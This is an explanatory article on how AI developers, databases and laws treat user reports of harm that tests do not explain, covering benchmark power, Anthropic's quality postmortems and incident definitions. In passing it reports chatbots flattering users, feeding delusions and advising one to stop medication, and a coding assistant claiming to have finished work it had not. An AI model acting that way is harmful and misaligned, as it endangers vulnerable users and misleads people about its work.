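# How AI evaluations treat harms that users report but no measurement explains

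## User reports, and what it means for a harm to have no measurable cause

A *user report* is a complaint, by a user or someone close to them, that an AI system has behaved wrongly or has hurt the user. It is an *unexplained report* as long as nobody has found a test result, a known fault or an established causal link that accounts for it. These reports mostly concern chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People disagree about how much weight such reports deserve, and part of the disagreement is about wording, because "no measurable cause" can describe several different situations.

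Two composite cases show the range.

A programmer has used the same AI coding assistant every day for half a year. After an update, it starts dropping instructions halfway through a task and calling functions that do not exist. She is fairly sure it did neither in the spring. Some of her colleagues agree, and others have noticed nothing. The AI developer's published scores for the new version are slightly higher than those for the old one.

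A man starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings about his idea in physics, and the chatbot encourages him. Five weeks later he sleeps three hours a night, no longer answers his friends, and believes he has made a discovery that powerful people want to suppress. His sister calls an ambulance and, once he is in hospital, writes to the company that runs the chatbot.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that many programmers thought Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, was worse than its predecessor. It conceded that in such cases it is hard to say what is wrong, or to be sure that one is not imagining it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) summarises accounts from users' families, who describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending with the emergency services being involved. The families rarely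 describe a single catastrophic reply.

The programmer's claim is about a system, so an engineer can in principle check it by running the system again. Evidence for the sister's claim about a person has to come from hospital notes, his unanswered messages and what his family saw. Neither claim implies the other. The assistant may really have become worse even if the programmer lost no more than an afternoon, and the chatbot may have written every reply as its makers intended even though the man is in hospital.

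### Three meanings of "no measurable cause"

Sometimes "no measurable cause" means that no score changes. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which a model's answers are scored. If the old and new versions of a model do equally well on the same benchmark, the outcome is a *null result*, meaning that the test found no difference or no fault. The value of a null result depends on how closely the tasks resemble the user's own, and on *statistical power*, the probability that a test detects a fault of a given size if the fault exists. Suppose the programmer's trouble begins only after two hours of work on one large project, and the benchmark consists of short, self-contained problems. The score will then stay the same however severe her trouble is.

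The phrase can also mean that nobody can reproduce the behaviour or trace it to a fault. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that the same input to a generative system can produce different outputs, and that it is hard to connect an output to particular choices about training data, model design or interface. An engineer who pastes in the programmer's request may get a perfect answer ten times in a row, but the programmer's saved transcript still proves that the bad answer occurred. Engineers may also be able to reproduce a behaviour reliably without knowing what causes it.

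In the remaining sense, the harm is evident but nobody has established what part the system played in it. *Causal attribution* is the judgement that an AI system contributed to a particular harm, and prior illness often complicates it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tabulates press and court accounts, listing the person's earlier vulnerability beside the chatbot's role. One entry concerns an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress whose delusions escalated after heavy use, while the chatbot encouraged them to cut off the people who were helping. Bipolar disorder can bring on psychosis without any chatbot use. Another entry concerns a man who was fragile after a breakup but had no reported psychiatric history. A chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and sever his social ties. The account alone cannot show how he would have fared without that advice, even though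 the advice looks damning.

More reports of the same kind do not remove the difficulty. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through a web form of the Human Line Project, a support group for people with experience of such harm. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report for delusional beliefs. The reports often describe such beliefs together with intensive use, a chatbot that seemed to confirm them, and serious consequences for work, relationships and health. But everyone who filled in the form had already connected the harm with a chatbot, so the sample can show how people who report such harm describe it, but not how often chatbots cause it.

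Each kind of ignorance needs a different remedy. A better benchmark may detect a decline that the current one misses, and better records may help an engineer find the fault. Neither would show whether the man with the physics theory would have fallen ill anyway, so a company that tells his sister its tests show no decline in the model has not answered her question.

### What developers can learn from their tests

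*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update, describes the usual routine. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

Most of the routine consists of *offline evaluations*, which are tests run on a model outside real use, usually before release. They include benchmarks and safety evaluations. At that time, safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The man in the composite case is not malicious, and he may never have mentioned suicide.

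Developers have since widened these tests. OpenAI added test sets on emotional reliance and mental health with a later update to GPT-5. A second model checks whether each output breaks company policy. Anthropic tests whole conversations about suicide and self-harm; Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also tests whether the model can change course in real conversations that users have shared and that have already become worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations on self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger, and reports results with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These tests improve on the one-question test, but they all grade what the model wrote and don't measure how users are affected.

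The selection of cases also limits what a score means. OpenAI drew its hardest tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A good score on these tests is evidence that a model has improved on known kinds of failure, but it does not measure how many users are getting into difficulty.

Expert testing is looser. OpenAI's staff spend time with each new model before launch, which they call "vibe checks", and other testers do *red teaming*, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. An experienced person can notice an oddity of tone that nobody thought to test for. But the testers are professionals who know what they are looking for, and they are unlikely to have months before launch to become attached to the model. Some developers also draw on ordinary use at this stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for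 Claude Opus 5, for example, includes informal reports from pilot use alongside its automated tests.

In an *A/B test*, a developer gives some real users a new version and others the old one, then compares their ratings and usage. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, all in aggregate. But a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot uses it a great deal and may be delighted with it. By these measures, the man with the physics theory would have looked satisfied for most of his five weeks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. According to the study, this may reflect a settled wish to defer to the machine as well as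 a short-sighted preference.

After release, developers can monitor actual use. In the same study, Sharma and colleagues had models classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, and signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief, in 0.048%. The researchers treat their figures for actual distortion as a likely lower bound, because a person who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single transcripts, so they could identify a troubling conversation but could not follow one person from early conversations to a later emergency.

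### Why slow harms escape tests of single replies

A static test gives a model a fixed input and grades its output. This works for harms contained in the output, such as a slur or a recipe for poison, but dependence and delusion are changes in the person. A series of replies may do damage even if each is acceptable alone, and a test that stops after one reply will miss that damage. Static tests also don't account for differences between users, although a warm and admiring answer may do one reader no harm and feed another's mania. Even a perfect grader would measure only the text, so finding out whether manipulative wording manipulates anyone requires studying the people who read it.

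Some evidence supports the part of this argument that concerns length. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour that now covers 26 models, scores the reply to a user's opening message. A supplement contains 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after the opening exchange. Those conversations run to between two and five turns, a turn being one message and its reply, so even the supplement covers only minutes, while the sister's letter covers weeks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated psychiatric patients to look for exchanges in which replies that seem helpful in isolation become increasingly harmful as they reinforce the patient's particular weakness. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) concludes that when harm builds up over many turns, there may be no single output that a reviewer can mark as wrong.

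Calendar time provides information that the number of turns does not. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, imagine a user who raises signs of mental-health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity about the subject if it happens within one conversation, but may point to higher risk if it is spread over ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a model or an evaluator who counts only text will treat them alike.

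Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took any account of human interaction by December 2023. Longer tests at OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened the argument's complaint about single replies. They have done much less to answer its complaint that evaluators measure text and not people, which is the one that bears on the sister's letter.

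Each method of studying chatbots' effects on people has limitations. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to different versions of a chatbot, which lets them isolate its effect. But the trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks, and the volunteers knew that researchers were recording them. Field studies follow natural use but do not support causal conclusions, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users spare real people the risk, but their behaviour becomes implausible over long periods, and they are poor at revealing dangers absent from the models' training data.

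The argument shows that a clean test result is compatible with harm, but not that harm took place. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use of companion chatbots, and says that the accounts do not establish causation. It uses its own experiments to suggest a possible mechanism, but does not claim that this mechanism explains those deaths.

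### Three questions and two errors

Much of the confusion over unexplained reports comes from letting one answer stand in for another. There are three questions:

1. Was the person harmed?
2. Did the AI system contribute?
3. What should the developer or evaluator do?

The man in hospital was plainly harmed, but whether an AI system caused the harm is an open question. In the programmer's case, the assistant may well have got worse, and the only doubt may be whether a few lost hours amount to harm. Action does not always have to wait until the cause is established. An eating-disorder support chatbot was taken out of service after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss and calorie restriction. Such advice is a fault in that kind of service even if no one can show that it made a particular user ill. Even where the fault is less obvious, several similar reports may form a *safety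 signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not establish cause. Definitions differ on whether any of these reports counts as an *incident*, an event that a database, law or company accepts as harm or near harm involving an AI system.

One of two possible mistakes in responding to a user report is to dismiss a real fault. The harm from this mistake grows with *exposure*, meaning how many people used the system and how much they used it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at a hundred million conversations a day, their rate of 0.076% would come to about 76,000 conversations daily with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. These conversations would not necessarily harm anyone, but a rate that looks negligible in a test can still matter when many people use the system.

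The other error is to act on a false alarm. An engineer may spend weeks looking for a decline that never happened, because the programmer misremembers how well the system worked in the spring. A company may make its chatbot colder towards everyone because of an illness that would have occurred without the chatbot, and people it was helping will lose some of that help.

Given the same evidence, a developer who responds to weaker reports will miss fewer real faults but respond to more that don't exist. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather, and people keep using the system in the meantime. The developer can require different amounts of evidence for different responses. Reading the man's transcripts, with his permission, takes an afternoon and deprives nobody of anything, so it requires far less evidence than withdrawing the model.

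## When tests find nothing wrong

In the composite case, the developer's scores count against the programmer's complaint. Anthropic investigated complaints like hers and published its findings in September 2025 and April 2026. Both times, the complaints had real causes, although the company had seen nothing that alarmed it in its usual tests.

### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The company admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) that it could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. By the end of the month the complaints had persisted and become more frequent, so Anthropic opened an investigation and found three bugs, all in the infrastructure that runs the models.

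One was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in very long inputs. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and many more requests started going to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Over the whole period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted.

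A bug that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because people send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 of them would have about a 30% chance of encountering the bug. But the errors were clustered, because once a request had landed on a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to land there too. One person could therefore get a long run of bad answers while a colleague got none. Customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud were hardly affected. A fault like this would leave some users unaffected, so it is only weak evidence against the programmer's report that some of her colleagues have noticed nothing.

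On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probability to *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear. A user might find a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The remaining bug was the hardest to pin down. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one at random from the likelier ones. Anthropic had rewritten the code that does the picking, which exposed a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The flaw sometimes excluded the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the flaw, but the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the original problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging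 tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Reproduction is a poor test of whether a complaint about such a bug is true. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change there. It rolled back the change on Opus 3 after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, despite what the company calls extensive investigation, but they rolled back the change there too. That decision is easy to defend when a rollback has so little downside.

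Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed all this. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it may write a wrong line, correct it, and still finish the task. A benchmark that checks only the finished task then records a success, even though the programmer saw the mistakes along the way. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company says it relied on them too heavily. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers looking for the bug often could not examine the bad answers. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to the servers.

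### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The next wave of complaints was mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces them to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not programs that call the models directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers from high to medium. At high, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company's tests detected slightly lower intelligence at medium but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted the loss. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see but found that most people left it unchanged. It restored the higher default on 7 April, calling the original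 decision the wrong tradeoff. A loss that is slight on average can still be serious on long, difficult jobs, and people doing those jobs have the most reason to complain.

On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

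Anthropic calls a session left idle for an hour a corner case, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ordinarily worked this way. Willison (2026) counted eleven such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. The testers' assumptions about normal use did not fit at least one heavy user.

The last change, made on 16 April, added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's words. Under the new line, the model was to write no more than 25 words between actions and keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after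 adding it.

One bad result out of many is weak evidence by itself. If a company runs twenty evaluations of a harmless change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will give a false alarm. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a false alarm less likely.

For weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was quietly rationing it. Anthropic replied that it never degrades its models on purpose, and it rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problem. The suspicion and the denial are more compatible than they seem, because all three changes reduced the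 text that the model had to write or process, whatever the motive.

### How small a fault a benchmark can detect

Even without privacy rules and masked bugs, an ordinary benchmark would have struggled to detect the routing error in its first weeks because it would have had too little statistical power. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a working model solves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark and that requests sent to a faulty server succeed only 40% of the time. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, the average falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, from 80% to 79.68%.

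A benchmark score also varies by chance, because the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For *n* tasks and a success rate *p* it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which for 500 tasks and a success rate of 80% comes to about 1.8 points. The chance variation is more than five times as large as the fall. A comparison of two versions contains the error of both scores, so its own standard error is about 2.5 points.

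To find out how many tasks would be enough, one first has to fix the *false alarm rate*, the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none. The usual choice is 5%. For a power of 80%, each version then needs roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

tasks, where *d* is the fall in the success rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false alarm rate and power. Because *d* is squared, halving the size of the fault quadruples the number of tasks.

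| Fault | Fall in average score | Tasks per version for 80% power | Power with 500 tasks per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests drop from 80% to 40% success | 0.32 points | about 245,000 | about 5% |
| A prompt line costs three points overall | 3 points | about 2,800 | about 22% |
| 16% of requests drop from 80% to 40% success | 6.4 points | about 610 | about 72% |

With 500 tasks, the test would detect the early August bug about as often as it would raise a false alarm. The same test would probably have detected the bug during the worst hour. But in the example, a user stuck on a faulty server sees her success rate fall from 80% to 40% in both periods.

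Engineers can also make an evaluation more sensitive without adding tasks, by putting the same questions to both versions. If a healthy server always gave the same answer to the same question, any right answer that turned wrong would be a sign of trouble. If the faulty servers spoiled half of the answers that would otherwise have been right, 500 questions, rather than 245,000, would give about an 80% chance of catching at least one spoiled answer. Real models' answers vary even when nothing is wrong, but repeating the same questions on both versions still removes part of the noise. Anthropic's first promise after the 2025 investigation was to build evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones.

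Adding tasks to an evaluation doesn't help if it never runs under the conditions where the fault occurs. Even a quarter of a million tasks run on healthy servers would miss a fault on other servers, and an evaluation that works through each task without a pause can't trigger a bug that begins after an hour of inactivity. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, and that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

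### What a null result is worth

Before any test, a developer who hears the programmer's complaint will think it more or less likely that there is a fault behind it. Call this the prior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a null result should lower it:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false alarm rate).

The odds of a fault are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none. If there is a fault, the test misses it and gives a null result with probability 1 − power. If there is no fault, the test gives a null result with probability 1 − false alarm rate. The fraction is the first of these two null-result probabilities divided by the second.

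Suppose the developer starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7 (0.43). A clean result from a test with 6% power, slightly more than the 500-task benchmark had against the early routing bug, multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.95 and lowers the probability to 29.8%. Five independent clean results from such tests would lower it only to about 29%. A clean result from a test with 80% power multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95 and lowers the probability to about 8%. A test that never reaches the faulty servers has power equal to its false alarm rate, so the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

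A test's statistical power depends on the size of the fault. The 610 tasks that give 80% power to detect a drop of 6.4 points give only about 5% power to detect a drop of 0.32. A clean result should therefore count as strong evidence against the claim that everybody is getting much worse answers, but as very little evidence against the claim that a few people are. If a developer announces that its tests show no decline without saying how large a decline they could have detected, readers can't judge what the result rules out.

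The sister's letter is an extreme case. A good score on a benchmark of single replies barely changes the probability that the chatbot harmed her brother.

People who distrust benchmarks tend to overlook that when a weak test finds nothing wrong, it gives no reason to believe a complaint more than before. Someone who thinks one complaint in twenty has a real fault behind it will still think so after a useless test finds nothing, and will lower the probability to about 1% after a good test finds nothing. Much of the disagreement over perceived decline is about that starting estimate.

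### How often such complaints are right

The two Anthropic investigations cannot provide the figure. A company has little reason to publish a long account of a complaint it could not confirm, so the published cases will mostly be ones where the users were right.

Records from inside a company are less selective. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident log from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Human reports also had a lower false alarm rate than the monitors, at 6.6% compared with 11.0%.

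These figures show that monitoring of AI services was immature, partly because nearly half of the services were still in development or preview. They do not show that 93% of complaints about a chatbot are correct, because the reports came from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, and every report had already become a ticket, unlike most complaints on a forum. Most of the severe incidents that the researchers read in detail concerned slow service or failed deployments, and 10.7% concerned poor answers. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools designed for other kinds of cloud service, and a monitor that counts failed requests will not register a wrong answer that arrives on time, so users often had to report bad output themselves.

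Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite the 38.3% as evidence that automated detection is necessary but not sufficient. They add that some harms are too diffuse for the company to detect, so it learns of them only if the people affected speak up. Human reports are also harder to handle. At Microsoft they were more likely to reach the wrong team first, and engineers took longer to deal with them.

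### The disputes of 2023

Much of the sceptics' case dates from 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had been there from the start. He also complained that OpenAI published so little about its changes that nobody could build dependable software on the model. In 2026 he concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems.

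The best-known attempt to settle the matter was a test on prime numbers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the test as first reported, the researchers gave each version 500 primes and asked whether each number was prime (described in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

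In AI Snake Oil's newsletter article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. Every number in the test was prime. They argued that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so testing only primes made the March version look very good and the June version very bad. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when the test used 500 composite numbers.

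A later version of the paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on such a set. Although the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to four in June.

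GPT-4 may have got its March score without any real skill at recognising primes. The researchers drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model using only the last digit could reject those numbers, call the rest prime, and score about 84%, which matches the March score. The match may be a coincidence, since the March version wrote out its steps and was right on seven of the eight numbers that the researchers checked by hand. The repaired test establishes that the model had stopped following an instruction, but not that it had lost an ability to recognise primes.

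A change in behavior can make a model worse for the person using it, even if its capability is intact. If her prompt used to produce a worked answer and now produces only the word "No", the product has become worse for her, even if rewording the request would still get the worked answer. This happened with Claude Code in 2026, which did worse work although the models it was built on had lost no capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior is sound, but it addresses only complaints about capability.

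In December 2023 users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", leaving code unfinished and telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any change was unintentional. The next month it released a version meant to reduce the laziness. The release suggests the behaviour was real, but does not show whether the model had got worse. It might have been just as lazy in November, when fewer people were looking for it.

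### Users who do their own measuring

By 2026 some users had months of their own logs to analyze. On 2 April, before Anthropic had reversed any of its three changes, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code on its public GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* recounts the complaint, in which she said that the tool had been ignoring instructions and claiming to have finished work that it had not. Her evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by the model. The complaint's text and figures are also in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), by benvanik, whose logs they describe.

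The most useful numbers are counts of what the model did before it changed a file, because a user's mood cannot alter them afterwards. Up to 12 February, the model read 6.6 files for every edit, but between 8 and 23 March it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

Other parts of the analysis are weaker. According to the analysis, a script for catching excuses, such as a claim that an error already existed, fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the analysis also describes the script as unnecessary during the good period, and it could not have fired before it was installed. For February, the analysis lists 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally takes at least one request. The February log must be incomplete, which makes the claim that requests then rose eightyfold unreliable. Claude wrote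 the analysis and ended it with a plea to have its ability to think restored.

In early March the user also went from running a few sessions at once to running five, ten or more, spread over ten projects. Supervising each session less could produce some of the same symptoms. This change cannot explain the start of the decline, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February.

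Anthropic's three changes cannot explain that either, because the earliest dates from 4 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that not every claim in the analysis is confirmed but that the symptoms it describes closely match the three causes, although the dates match less well. A likelier cause for February is the arrival of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the comparison may partly be between two models.

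Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, disputed one of the central claims. The analysis had linked the decline to a change in March, after which the stored logs no longer contained the model's reasoning. Cherny answered that this change affected only the display, and that Claude may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it read the logs. But the analysis had also estimated the length of the reasoning from a piece of data attached to each block. Where both were visible, the length of this data closely tracked the length of the reasoning. By that estimate, the typical block had shrunk by about two thirds by late February, before the reasoning disappeared from the logs. Cherny said that two changes in February would have had an effect on this, and that Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. Both sides accepted that something had changed in February, but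 they disagreed about whether it had done any damage.

Other outside measurements conflict. Nolan reports that Veracode, a company that tests the security of code, found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks done by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That is hardly a decline, but Veracode was comparing models, and the faults were in the tool around them. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure is hard to interpret because it combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks.

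A blind comparison would at least keep the user's expectations from influencing the result. The programmer could receive twenty tasks, each done by both the old and the new version, unlabeled and in random order, and try to identify the new version's work. She would get fifteen or more right by guessing only about 2% of the time, so fifteen would be good evidence that she can tell the versions apart. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the fault might not have affected any of the work she compared. If it affects 0.8% of requests and each task takes a single request, there is an 85% chance that it affects none of her twenty tasks.

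## Which reports count under safety frameworks, incident databases and laws

A programmer with months of logs can support a complaint about an AI tool with counts of what the tool did. People who report distress rarely have such counts. Whether anyone must record their reports, investigate them or tell a regulator depends on the rules of the relevant safety framework, incident database or law. These rules differ in how strong a link they require between the AI system and the harm, and in which kinds of harm they cover.

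In another composite case, a woman has talked every evening for a year to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner. After an update, its replies become brisk and rather formal. For six weeks she sleeps badly, cries often and avoids her friends, though she keeps going to work and does not see a doctor. She writes to the company. A reviewer would find no faulty replies in her transcripts, and the model's test scores have not changed.

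### Databases and the OECD definition

The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, has the loosest rule for what counts. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". A report can therefore qualify without proof that the harm happened or that the system caused it. An earlier definition covered situations in which AI systems had caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. The newer wording lets the database record a claim while it is still disputed. The woman's report would qualify, but the entry would be evidence only that she had made the allegation.

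A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also takes submissions from the public and includes events that merely might cause harm. But its definition requires a "sudden" event that has become public. The update to the chatbot was sudden, but the woman's distress built up over weeks, and so far she has told only the company. Even if she went public, an editor could admit her case only by treating the update, rather than her distress, as the event.

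The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has written a definition of an AI incident that governments can share. It describes an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harms including injury or harm to a person's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, a system that works as designed can still be involved in an incident. A series of events can also include harm that builds up over many conversations. The harm to health does not have to be serious, because the OECD defines serious incidents separately.

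However, "leads to" means that the AI system caused the harm, not just that someone says it did. The OECD calls events that are only potentially harmful "AI hazards". An unexplained report doesn't fit well as either an incident or a hazard. The woman's distress is more than a potential harm because it has already happened, but nobody can confidently call it an incident without knowing whether the chatbot caused it. The OECD has no separate term for actual harm that an AI system may have caused.

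Which reports a database counts depends as much on how it finds cases as on how it defines them. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws its cases from reputable news media, so it would miss a private letter to a company even if the letter met the full definition.

Definitions also leave open how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether harm from one model to many people is one incident or many. If the update distressed a thousand users, editors could defend recording either one incident with a thousand victims or a thousand incidents.

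### Tangible and intangible harm

After a database accepts a report, somebody may classify the harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a framework for this in 2023. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

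A harm can be observable even if no AI test detects it. The man with the physics theory was admitted to hospital, and that is on record whatever the chatbot's benchmark scores were. The woman's case is less clear. She observes her own sleeplessness, and her friends may notice her absence, but there is no injury, lost income or damaged property. Her harm would probably be classified as intangible. If she had lost her job because of it, the financial loss would be tangible. The classification therefore depends on the consequences of distress, which are an imperfect guide to how bad the distress was.

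The AI Incident Database uses CSET's framework as one of several classification schemes, and a harm classified as intangible can still be real. The database keeps entries whose harm is intangible, but an analyst who counts only tangible harms and presents the total as the number of people harmed will leave those entries out. No scheme has been applied to the whole database, so a search by type of harm will miss unclassified entries.

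Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, classifies incidents by technical cause and lets editors mark each cause as "known" or "potential". That would suit the woman's report better than a yes-or-no choice about cause, because an editor could list the update as a potential cause without asserting that it caused the harm.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

A report accepted into an incident database has few consequences for a company beyond embarrassment. Legal definitions are narrower, but a report that meets one can oblige the company to investigate and to answer to a regulator.

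Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One of these outcomes must actually occur, so near misses do not count.

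Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (roughly, the companies that develop them and put them on the market) to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

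The 15-day time limit starts when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. A company that has received a complaint but formed no view about what caused the harm could argue that the 15 days have not begun. A regulator could reply that the Act allows incomplete reports so that companies do not wait, but the wording does not rule out the company's argument.

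#### What the Commission means by a malfunction

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how to apply these terms. The Commission released it for consultation on 26 September 2025, nearly eight weeks after the Act's deadline for the guidance. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

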